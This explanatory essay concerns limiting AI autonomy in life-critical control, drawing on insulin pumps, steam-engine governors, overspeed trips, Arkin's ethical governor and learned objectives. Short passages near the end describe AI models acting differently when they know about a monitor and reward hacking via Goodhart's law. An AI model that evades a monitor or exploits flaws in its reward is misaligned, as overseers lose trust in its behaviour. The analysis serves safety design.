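# How much autonomy to give AI systems in life-critical control, and how to limit it

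## What does it mean to give an AI system control of something lives depend on?

Automatic control is the use of a device to keep some quantity, such as engine speed or room temperature, near a wanted value without a person making each adjustment. Lives now depend on some of these devices, which dose insulin, steer cars and help to fly aircraft. A growing number contain artificial intelligence, meaning that software derived part of their behaviour from data instead of an engineer writing it as rules. Companies have also begun to connect general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to industrial equipment. Giving an AI system control involves many decisions about the terms on which it operates, and most of the safety depends on those terms.

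### The feedback loop

One example is the small device that hundreds of thousands of people wear to deliver insulin automatically. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so the person needs outside insulin to survive (*The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas*, a 2025 review). With too little insulin, blood glucose rises, which can kill within days and harms small blood vessels over years. Too much insulin lowers glucose, and a severe low can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness.

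Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the patient's blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures it. The controller, a program on the pump or a phone, compares each reading with the setpoint, a target value that people chose. It uses the difference, called the error, to calculate a dose, and the actuator, here the pump, delivers it. Glucose responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. In the systems that Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025) reviewed in *Closed-loop therapy*, it repeats every 5 to 10 minutes.

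A pump can also run without the loop. MiniMed, which makes the 780G pump, describes this manual mode in a guide for school nurses. The pump follows a stored schedule of background insulin rates and needs no sensor, so it delivers the scheduled dose whether glucose is high or dangerously low.

How does a controller turn an error into a dose? Suppose the target is 100 mg/dL and the sensor reads 160, so the error *e* is 60. A common recipe, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, computes the output *u* as

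*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The *K*p term responds to the current error, the *K*i term to the accumulated error, and the *K*d term to how quickly the error is growing or shrinking. Engineers tune the three constants. The 780G uses a PID controller that also accounts for insulin already given, according to Royston and colleagues. The Omnipod 5, a rival product, uses model predictive control. Every five minutes, it forecasts glucose over the next hour and doses to keep the forecast near the target.

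Delays make it hard to control glucose automatically. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, notes that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose, most noticeably after meals and during exercise. Insulin delivered under the skin then takes time to reach the bloodstream. A controller that waits for glucose to rise after lunch therefore acts too late, and a strong response to the rise can leave surplus insulin working after the food has been absorbed, which the pump cannot remove. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, gives slow absorption as the reason that commercial products are "hybrid", meaning that the machine manages glucose between meals and overnight, while the user tells it about food.

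### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability, autonomy and authority are different things, though people routinely treat them as one. Capability is how well a system can do a task. Autonomy is how far it can act without a person deciding or approving each action. Authority is what the system is permitted and physically able to change, by how much, how fast and for how long.

A person with diabetes might sleep wearing an insulin pump in manual mode, with a phone on the nightstand that runs a leading AI model. The model can read months of glucose records, explain the pattern and propose better settings, but it has no connection to the pump and so no control over the insulin. The pump, which just follows a clock and a table of rates, is about as simple as a controller can be. Yet it delivers a potentially lethal drug all night without anyone confirming each dose.

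Writers on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools) also distinguish what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, notes that being able to give medication does not authorise a robot to give it in a clinic, because permission depends on the setting, not on the robot's capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unsupervised.

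In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems to staff who could do a job alone but must still seek approval. They also cap autonomy by capability, so a system that can only return results when called gets the lowest of five levels. That cap suits the office software agents the paper is about, but it is poorly suited to control engineering. A PID loop does no reasoning or planning, yet people let it run unattended because its job is narrow and its behaviour is known. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope.

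### The parts of a grant

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a level of autonomy at which an agent acts alone within "a bounded authority envelope". Whoever grants such authority to a machine that acts on the physical world has to decide which variables the controller may change, over what range, how fast, for how long and in which conditions. They also have to decide who can override the controller and whether it may alter itself. Enough is public about the 780G to answer all of these questions.

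The controller sets the background, or basal, rate of insulin and can add correction doses. According to Medtronic's *SmartGuard™ technology*, the program adjusts the basal rate every five minutes towards a target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, and adds corrections only when the basal rate has reached its maximum and glucose is above 120. The user chooses among these three targets, which the manufacturer fixed. Users of another manufacturer's system, Omnipod 5, can choose a target from 110 to 150 mg/dL in steps of 10, and can set different targets for different times of day, according to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2021).

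*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2024 review, gives two caps on how much and how fast the 780G can correct: 12 corrections an hour, and 8% of the person's usual daily insulin in 45 minutes. Since the controller acts every five minutes, it can't make more than 12 corrections an hour anyway, so only the 8% cap restricts it. Someone who uses 40 units a day could receive at most 3.2 units of automatic correction in 45 minutes.

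A system also needs a limit on how long it can keep acting. The 8% cap applies to each 45-minute period, and a day contains 32 of them, so the cap alone would permit about two and a half times the normal daily dose in 24 hours. Other checks guard against this. The program predicts whether a correction would take glucose below 79 mg/dL within two hours, though that prediction relies on the same sensor. The pump also stops all delivery at an hourly maximum, which it calculates from the user's settings and not from the sensor. Withholding insulin can also cause harm, and the designers did limit how long that can last. In manual mode, the pump can stop delivery when glucose runs low, but it resumes after two hours even if the reading is still low.

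An automated insulin system's authority depends partly on its hardware and the drug it delivers. An Omnipod holds 200 units of standard insulin. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2024 review, mentions that some people with high insulin needs fill it with a double-strength version. The pod then holds 400 units, and each pulse delivers twice the insulin that the unchanged software records.

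The conditions of use cover both patients and equipment. MiniMed (2026) restricts the 780G to people with type 1 diabetes aged 7 and over and people with type 2 aged 18 and over, and warns against automatic mode for anyone who needs fewer than 8 or more than 250 units of insulin a day. Automatic mode also requires a working glucose sensor. Anyone who grants control on such conditions has to specify what happens when one of them fails. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), distinguishes systems that can switch off from systems that must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk, such as a ship days from port. Insulin delivery belongs to the second group, because a person cannot go without insulin for long. When the Omnipod 5 loses its sensor signal for more than 20 minutes, it delivers the lower of its own adaptive basal rate and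 the programmed one.

The user and the machine can each override the other. A user can stop all insulin delivery with the "Suspend All Delivery" command (MiniMed, 2026) or switch off only the automatic corrections. Setting a temporary target for exercise also blocks those corrections, and *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a 2024 position statement from two diabetes associations, counts this among the setting's main safety features. The machine reduces a meal dose if it predicts that the dose will cause low blood glucose within four hours. Users can get more insulin than the program proposes by declaring more carbohydrate than they are eating, though the manufacturer advises against this.

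Some insulin delivery systems are allowed to alter their own control to a degree. The 780G and the Omnipod 5 adjust their dosing based on the wearer's recent insulin history, while Tandem's Control-IQ does no adaptive learning. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (2025), the Omnipod 5 sets its adaptive basal rate at half the average daily insulin over the last four or five pods, weighting recent pods differently from older ones. The formula stays fixed, and only a number in it changes. Even this limited adaptation creates a hazard, because a user who changes insulin strength must erase the history first, or the program will keep dosing from figures that no longer mean the same thing.

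### Scales of automation

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does by itself came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remote-controlled vehicles at a time when divers were nearing the limits of safe depth and fully independent robots were out of reach. The work had to be shared between an operator and a computer, and they set out ten ways of sharing it. In the form that later writers adopted, the scale runs roughly as follows:

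1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
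10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Other bodies have since written similar scales, including the European aviation regulator's AI levels and the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation.

The 780G operates at different levels for different functions. It adjusts basal insulin itself and shows the result on a screen, which is about level 7. For meals, it calculates a dose and waits for the person to confirm it, which is level 5. For the choice of target, it is at level 1. An average of these levels wouldn't describe any of the functions. A level also leaves out most of the terms on which the pump is given control. A pump with its corrections capped at 8% of the daily dose and a pump with no cap would both score 7, though only the uncapped pump could deliver its entire reservoir to a sleeping child.

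Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) repaired part of this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function gets its own level, so a system has a profile in place of a score. Here is the 780G's:

| Function | Basal insulin and corrections | Meal doses |
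|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensor reads glucose | Person estimates and enters the food; sensor reads glucose |
| Analysing information | Program estimates trend and need | Program calculates a dose and checks for a later low |
| Selecting a decision | Program sets the dose | Program proposes, person confirms, program may trim |
| Carrying out the action | Pump delivers | Pump delivers once the person starts it |

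The profile shows where a person still contributes. For meals, the person mainly contributes knowledge that the sensor cannot supply in time. Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. The four functions leave out range, rate, duration and self-alteration, so a designer needs the list as well as the profile.

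### How much to grant

The first argument for more autonomy is that a controller can make decisions more often than people can. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 dosing decisions a day, including at night and on weekends, and applies the same rule each time. No clinic or family has enough people to do that. People also forget. Royston and colleagues report that up to half of adolescents skip or delay insulin for meals or snacks, and that closed-loop systems improve glucose control without adding episodes of low blood sugar. Limiting a controller to a small role therefore also harms people, and this harm is easy to overlook because it doesn't result from anything a machine did.

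This has to be weighed against rare but severe failures. If a million people wear the same pump, its software makes 288 million decisions a day, and a fault that occurs once in a billion decisions would occur about twice a week. Human mistakes are far more common, but they happen separately, while a software fault is present in every pump at once. A good average record reveals little about such a fault.

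People can also lose the skill to take over. Overriding a machine requires time, knowledge and practice, and according to the University of York essay, rarely used skills fade. Someone whose pump has managed every night for ten years may have forgotten how to manage a night without it. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, once people stop supervising individual steps, failures tend to come from design rather than execution. An overdose at night might then trace back to a constant in the code, a faulty sensor, a prescriber's settings or a snack the user falsely logged, and each party would have grounds to blame another.

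These considerations apply to different parts of the controller's authority, so whether to give it "more or less autonomy" is a poor question. Speed and consistency favour letting it make small, frequent adjustments without asking. Rare severe failures favour tight caps on the size and rate of those adjustments, which sacrifice little of that benefit. The decision is harder when a benefit requires a looser cap, as is about to happen with insulin delivery. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a new consensus definition of a "fully closed loop", under which the system must perform without requiring users to announce meals or exercise, and reports that neural-network controllers are in phase 3 trials.

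For meals, this is a step from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. On the list, it is a change in range and rate. If someone uses 40 units of insulin a day and about half goes to three meals, each meal needs between 6 and 7 units. Under the 780G's present cap, automatic corrections would take about an hour and a half to deliver that much. To cover lunch in time without being prompted, a controller needs permission to give larger doses faster, based on a sensor reading alone.

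## What does the steam-engine governor show about limiting AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A controller allowed to give larger doses faster reacts more strongly to each error it measures. Engineers learned what strong reactions can do from the centrifugal governor, which regulated the speed of early steam engines. Software meant to restrain AI is now also called a governor, though the two are less alike than one might expect from the name.

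### Watt's governor

The idea for the steam-engine governor came from flour mills. Millstones tend to separate as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so millwrights used devices called lift-tenters to sense the speed and press the stones back together. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces the governor to a visit that Matthew Boulton, James Watt's partner, made to the Albion Mill in London, where a centrifugal pendulum operated the lift-tenter. By the end of the 1780s, Boulton and Watt had put such a pendulum on their engines. They tried to keep it secret, but the first copy appeared in 1793.

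The engine turns an upright spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When a mill hand disconnects a machine, the load falls and the engine speeds up. The balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms narrows the steam valve opening. With less steam, the engine slows and the balls sink until the opening suits the new load. In control terms, the engine is the plant, the balls are the sensor, and their weight and the geometry of the linkage determine the setpoint.

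Watt's device doesn't hold the speed exactly. Each valve opening goes with one position of the balls, and so with one speed. A heavy load needs a wide-open valve, which the engine gets only by running slower. Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), wrote the equation of motion for this type of regulator as

*M* d*v*/d*t* = *P* − *R* − *F*(*v* − *V*)

where *M* is the machine's inertia, *v* its speed, *V* the wanted speed, *P* the driving power, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the regulator's response. At a steady speed the left side is zero, so *v* = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*. A lasting change in power or load therefore leaves a lasting error, which a stronger regulator shrinks but never removes.

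Watt's governor corrects speed only in proportion to the current error. Maxwell called such devices "moderators". By his definition, a true governor has an extra moving part that keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high and reverses when it is too low. That part accumulates the error, as the integral term does in an insulin pump's PID formula.

### Hunting

As governors spread, engineers found that friction in the mechanism could make an engine "hunt", meaning its speed surged above and below the target without settling. Designs that removed the lasting error in speed often became unstable too. According to Bissell, astronomers had the same problem when they used governors to keep a telescope pointed at a star as the Earth turned, and George Airy showed mathematically in 1840 that such a system could become unstable. Maxwell came to the subject through an electrical experiment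 that needed a coil to spin at constant speed.

One governor used in such experiments, built by Fleeming Jenkin, had an adjustable strength. As the operator turned it up, the regulation became faster and faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell showed why. After a small disturbance, the error can die away, grow, or oscillate with shrinking or growing swings. For Jenkin's governor, the error dies away only if

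(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) · *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

where *B* is the inertia of the governor's moving part, *Y* the damping on that part, and *G* how strongly its movement brakes the machine. Raising *G* eventually breaks the condition, and raising *Y* restores it, so Maxwell recommended hanging the governor's weight in a viscous liquid. The machine's own inertia *M* appears in the condition as well. A governor that is steady on a light machine can dance on a heavier one, so nobody can establish that a governor is safe without knowing what it will govern.

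Maxwell could not solve the general problem of governor stability. For a compound governor with three moving pieces, he found two conditions necessary for stability but did not prove that they were sufficient. Engineers had already put that governor to use. Edward Routh supplied the missing mathematics in an essay that won a Cambridge prize in 1877, nine years after Maxwell's paper.

### Delay

Delay can make a loop unstable even when the controller is otherwise well designed. Let *e*(*k*) be the error at step *k*, and suppose that each correction removes a fraction *K* of the error the controller measures. With fresh measurements,

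*e*(*k*+1) = (1 − *K*) *e*(*k*)

The error shrinks whenever 1 − *K* lies between −1 and 1, so any *K* between 0 and 2 works. If the measurement is one step old,

*e*(*k*+1) = *e*(*k*) − *K* *e*(*k*−1)

and the error dies away only for *K* between 0 and 1. An error of 100 that appears at step 0 develops like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data, *K* = 1.5 | 100 | −50 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.3 | −3.1 | 1.6 |
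| Data one step old, *K* = 1.5 | 100 | 100 | −50 | −200 | −125 | 175 | 362.5 |
| Data one step old, *K* = 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 10.9 |

In the middle row, the error has overshot to −50 by step 2, but the controller is still responding to the 100 it measured at step 1, so it subtracts another 150 and takes the error to −200. The longer the delay, the smaller the corrections have to be. For data *n* steps old, the upper limit on *K* is 2 sin(π/(4*n* + 2)), which is about 0.15 when *n* is 10.

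The same arithmetic applies to people who supervise a fast system through slow reports. Suppose a hospital committee reads last month's log from an automatic sedation system, finds the doses 10% too high and orders a 10% cut, unaware that the engineers made the same cut two weeks earlier. Patients now get too little, and after the next report the committee will order an increase. The committee could make smaller changes, but patients would then stay on the wrong dose for longer.

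Small changes are enough only if the error stays the same size while people deliberate. Suppose instead that the error doubles at every step unless corrected. A *K* of 2 removes it at once if the data is current, but no value of *K* works if the data is one step old. Values up to 1 are too weak to stop the growth, and values of 1 or more are too strong to be stable. Supervisors of a system that can go wrong this quickly need something on the spot that acts as fast as the system does.

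A controller can also compensate for delay by recording its corrections. If it subtracts its last correction from the old measurement, it recovers the present error, and any *K* between 0 and 2 works again. The 780G does something similar when it accounts for insulin already given. This method fails if the estimate of the present error is wrong, as it is after an unannounced meal or when a tube is blocked.

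### The governor and the trip

A steam turbine has a second device that limits its speed, an overspeed trip, which shuts off the steam only when the speed passes a threshold. Turbomachinery Magazine's *How steam turbine protection system works* (2013) puts the threshold at 10% above the maximum continuous speed, and warns that people often confuse protection with control, which are entirely separate systems. The names add to the confusion, since IHRDC's industry glossary entry for *overspeed governor* describes a device that only trips the turbine.

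The trip has to work when the governor has failed, so Turbomachinery Magazine's *Overspeed protection system design verification and testing* requires the two to be independent. The trip also has to be fast. Emerson's *Ovation Turbine Overspeed Protection* gives a guideline of less than 40 milliseconds for it to react, not counting the time the valves take to close. A rotor that would double its speed in five seconds after losing its load, with the steam still flowing, would gain about 0.8% in 40 milliseconds. If a person needed one second to notice and react, the rotor would gain 20% in that time.

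A trip can't oscillate, because it does not reverse its own action. But it does need a safe stopped state. A turbine has one, whereas a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for more than a few hours. An engineer who promises a "governor" for an AI system should therefore say whether it is a regulator or a trip, because the two require different evidence. A regulator requires evidence that the loop is stable, while a trip requires evidence that the threshold is right, the reaction is fast enough and stopping does no harm.

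### What a regulator has to know

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proposed a limit on what any regulator can achieve. His law of requisite variety, as worded in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, holds that a regulator must have at least as much variety (the number of distinguishable states) as the system it regulates. If twelve kinds of disturbance each need a different response, a regulator with only three responses cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than four. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

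Ashby's law doesn't rule out limiting a complex AI system with something simple. The law restricts a regulator that must answer each disturbance separately, which is harder than stopping the machine. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that variety can also fall by itself. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons. An overspeed trip also has just two states, and shutting off the steam brings the turbine to rest whatever made it run too fast.

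*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes a bolder claim, now known as the good regulator theorem. The state of a system and the action of a regulator together produce an outcome, and a good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Suppose that, in one particular state, the regulator's actions sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to B. Always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall would make the results more predictable, so the best regulator must produce a single outcome for each state. If several actions give that outcome, the designer can keep just one. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

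Critics have attacked nearly every part of Conant and Ashby's theorem. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismiss those as unnecessarily complex. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues observe in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), this means the proof falls short of the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. The theorem also measures success by low entropy, which need not be good. A pump that held a patient's glucose at a steady 400 mg/dL would get a perfect score. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth notes that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system perfectly, and that a device that merely copies its input would count as a model.

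In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every ball rolls into the hole. A putter stuck at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator on this green, and it passes the test for a model of the hole's position even though it contains no information about that position. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats a later result, the internal model principle, as the rigorous replacement for that test. According to this principle, under certain assumptions, a controller can perfectly reject a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. Thobani replies that a bicycle's suspension spring also meets that definition of a model.

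Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but allow that the beliefs may be trivial. Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem applies only to a regulator that takes in information before it knows its task, stores as little of it as possible, and later faces tasks so varied that any difference in what it learned could matter. To act optimally, it must store the equivalent of a probability for each state of the system. Watt's governor does not meet these conditions, because it stores nothing and has one task. A general-purpose AI model comes much closer, because it learns from huge amounts of data before anyone gives it a task. So the original theorem does not show that a limiter needs a model of the AI system, but the repaired version gives some reason to expect that the AI system will have a model of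 its surroundings.

A side remark in Conant and Ashby may be more useful to control engineers than their theorem. They distinguish regulators that act only after an error occurs from regulators that respond to its cause. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but when icy air blows over the animal, nerves in the skin trigger the response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first method "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error must occur before the regulator acts. Watt's governor uses this method, correcting the engine's speed only after it has changed. A person who tells an insulin pump about lunch gives it advance warning of a rise in blood sugar, and a fully closed loop that drops meal announcements loses that warning.

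### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, named a safeguard for armed robots the "ethical governor" after Watt's device. As he explains in UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, it allows an attack only if an obligation derived from a human commander requires it and neither the laws of war nor the rules of engagement prohibit it.

The robot's ordinary software proposes a strike. The governor turns data from sensors and maps into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", checks them against the prohibitions, and blocks the strike if any match. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the strike if it finds none. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination with the least collateral damage, and compares that damage with a table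 of how much is allowed for a target of that military importance. If it blocks a strike, it reports the reason to the robot's planning software.

Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone whose ordinary software attacked every enemy it identified. When the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a point to release the weapon that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

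Despite its name, this device has little in common with Watt's. It passes or blocks a command, as an overspeed trip lets an engine run or shuts it down, and doesn't measure an error or steer anything back towards a target. A later version, which UNODA also describes, is closer to Watt's. In that project, a small robot watches a person with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver, and intervenes to restore their relationship when it strays outside acceptable bounds.

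In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman considers Arkin's goal impossible. A formal system that captured all moral reasoning would need both the rules and a complete description of the situation, and combat changes too quickly for anyone to write that description. Arkin concedes that ethical rules are abstract, that their terms are open to interpretation, and that they conflict in particular cases. In 2017 he thought use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". But his standard for robots is the human soldier, not moral perfection. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, and it doesn't feel anger or fear.

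Fleischman shows that no such filter can be complete. That would matter less if the filter were added to a robot that was going to fire anyway, since a filter that only blocks strikes can't cause more of them. But armies may use the filter as a reason to remove the person who approves each strike, and then some attacks will happen that the person would have refused.

Arkin and Fleischman both cite the July 1988 disaster in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Arkin attributes it partly to the crew fitting contradictory information to what they expected, a failing that engineers could keep out of a robot. Fleischman blames a software error in which the ship's system gave the climbing airliner a tracking label that had belonged to a descending fighter jet. If he is right, an ethical governor fed by the same system would have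 received a report of a descending fighter, and its rule against attacking civilians would never have applied. Even flawless rules can fail in this way, because the governor applies them only to the situation its sensors report.

### Testing the comparison

Watt's governor had four advantages: it had to control only one number, the engine's speed; people knew what speed they wanted; the engine did not learn; and the engine had no model of the governor. How far these advantages apply elsewhere depends on what is being controlled. In an insulin pump, the controller corresponds to the governor and the patient's glucose to the engine. When people try to limit a general-purpose AI model, the model corresponds to the engine.

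For insulin, the first two facts hold well. Glucose is a single number, though the sensor reads it late, and the user picks a target from a short list. The third holds less well because the body's response to insulin changes with exercise and illness, even though the body doesn't learn to defeat the pump. Settings that suited a patient in May may be too strong in June. The fourth holds for glucose but not for users, who know how their pump behaves and sometimes declare food they haven't eaten to get more insulin. A designer who tests the controller only on simulated glucose will miss this behavior.

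With a general-purpose model, all four are in doubt. No single number measures whether a model's conduct is acceptable, and people don't agree on a target, for much the same reasons Arkin gives about ethical rules. A model may stay fixed while in use, but its developer can replace it, and new instructions or stored notes can change its behaviour in the meantime. Maxwell's condition included the machine's inertia, and the results of testing an AI limiter likewise depend on the model used in the test.

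The fourth and most serious difference is that a general-purpose model can have information about its monitor, from its training data or its current task, and can act on it, while a steam engine runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Training can make this worse, because developers who penalise only the bad behaviour that a monitor catches also favour any bad behaviour that it misses.

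Part of the comparison still holds if engineers attach the limit to the equipment instead of the model. Pressure, temperature and speed are single numbers with known limits, whoever or whatever gives the commands. Engineers already build more refined limits than the trip, such as the reference governor, which adjusts the targets a controller receives to keep the plant within bounds. A trip at 110% of rated speed will stop a turbine from racing under a human operator, a PID loop or a language model, provided none of them can alter it. But the trip won't prevent any of them from shutting the turbine down while a hospital depends on its power.

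## Should the controller hold a fixed setpoint or pursue a learned objective?

Equipment limits restrict what a controller can do, but designers must also decide what it should aim for. An insulin pump tries to keep glucose near a target that a person picked from a menu, whereas a system trained by trial and error repeats whatever behaviour scored well in training. Most designs fall between these two and differ in how much of the controller is learned from data.

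### Four designs

The PID controller doesn't learn or optimise anything while it runs, and people choose its setpoint and formula. Engineers can still use data to pick its three constants, by trying out settings on the real equipment and keeping the ones that score best on a chosen performance measure. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls this controller tuning. The tuned controller still has the known behaviour of a PID controller.

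Model predictive control keeps the fixed target and adds a model of the plant, which engineers traditionally derive from physics or physiology. At each step, the controller searches for the series of doses *u* that minimises

*J* = Σ (*g* − *G*)² + *λ* Σ *u*²

where *g* is the forecast glucose at each future step, *G* the target and *λ* a price on using insulin. It delivers only the first dose, takes a new reading and solves the problem again. Engineers can also impose limits, such as a maximum dose. A limit differs from a penalty, because the controller will pay a penalty whenever it gains enough elsewhere. The controller in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* has both kinds of term: it must keep doses within a permitted set, and it pays a cost for settling outside a glucose zone that lies between 70 and 140 mg/dL.

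The next step is to learn the model but keep the target. Training adjusts the model *f* to minimise the squared error of its predictions,

Σ (*x*next − *f*(*x*, *u*))²

where *x* is the patient's state and *x*next the state that actually followed. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, a neural network forecasts glucose, and a program uses the forecast to suggest a correction dose *i* if glucose is above 180 two hours after a meal. It picks the dose that minimises (*g* − 120)² + 10*i*². Suppose the network forecasts 160 after 2 units, 125 after 3 and 95 after 4. The costs are 1,640, 115 and 785, so the program suggests 3 units. A person wrote down the 120, but the choice of 3 units depends on a forecast that came from data. If this patient would really fall to 65 after 3 units, nothing in the cost reveals it. Schoellig and colleagues show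 how this can happen with a car on bumpy ground. Where the car had no measurements and the model made the wrong assumptions about the terrain, its predictions were both wrong and overconfident.

Engineers can also train a network to copy the doses that a predictive controller would give, because the copy runs much faster. Unless the target is one of the network's inputs, it is only implicit in the example doses, and nobody can change it without retraining the network.

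Reinforcement learning drops the target. After each action *u* in state *x*, the system receives a reward *r*, and training searches for the rule that maximises the expected total

E[ Σ *γ*^*k* · *r*(*x*, *u*) ]

where *k* counts the steps and *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. People usually write the reward, but no person writes the rule that results. In some systems the reward is learned too, for instance from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Schoellig and colleagues list the built-in guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something added, such as an external safety filter.

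Holding a setpoint can be written as maximising a reward, where the reward is the negative of the distance from the setpoint. The difference between the two approaches therefore depends on what the objective measures, whether it has a maximum value, and how many ways the system has to increase it.

### What a glucose objective leaves out

Suppose a designer sets a glucose controller to minimise the squared distance from 110 mg/dL. A reading of 50 gets a penalty of (50 − 110)² = 3,600, and so does a reading of 170, although 50 is dangerous and 170 is within the usual range of 70 to 180. If the designer instead awards a point for every reading in range, the controller scores the same for 75 and falling as for 120 and steady.

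*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* uses a cost that corrects both faults:

*a* · max(0, 70 − *g*)² + *b* · max(0, *g* − 180)²

Here *g* is the forecast and not the current reading, and *a* is larger than *b*, so lows cost more than highs. Two more terms penalise large doses and abrupt changes of dose. This table compares the three objectives, with *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and a forecast ten minutes ahead:

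| Glucose (mg/dL) | Squared distance from 110 (cost) | In range (reward) | Weighted cost of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, steady | 3,600 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 75, falling by 2 a minute | 1,225 | 1 | 2,250 |
| 120, steady | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 170, steady | 3,600 | 1 | 0 |
| 200, steady | 8,100 | 0 | 400 |

Other designers penalize the direction in which glucose is moving. The controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* applies no penalty while glucose is inside a zone but penalizes a rapid rise, so it reacts to a meal sooner. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes systems that go further because users don't announce their meals. They fit a curve to recent glucose readings, estimate the probability of a disturbance such as a meal, and give an early dose scaled to that probability and to the person's daily insulin.

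The reward weights also determine how much of one harm is accepted to avoid another, and designers may not notice this. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learns meal doses from a reward averaged over up to five hours after eating. Each glucose reading earns 0.5 between 70 and 180 mg/dL, −0.8 between 180 and 300, and −1.5 between 30 and 70. In one comparison, a dose that kept glucose in range 58.3% of the time scored slightly worse than one that kept it in range 53.3% of the time, because the first dose caused more lows, which carry the heavier penalty.

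But the reward is the same at every glucose level within a band. Moving an hour from the low band into range gains 2.0 points, and moving an hour from the high band into range gains 1.3. A system that maximises this reward would therefore allow an hour at 35 mg/dL to avoid anything over about an hour and a half at 185, even though the first can cause a seizure and the second is barely out of range. A penalty that grows with the size of the error removes this trade-off but creates others.

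### The case against open-ended maximisation

Suppose a clinic ranks the pump settings of 1,000 patients by time in range, and five of these patients wear a faulty sensor that always reads 120. Only those five score 100%. They make up 1% of the top 500 but half of the top ten, and the setting the clinic picks as best will come from one of them. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When an AI system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured, researchers call it reward hacking. A well-known example is a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race.

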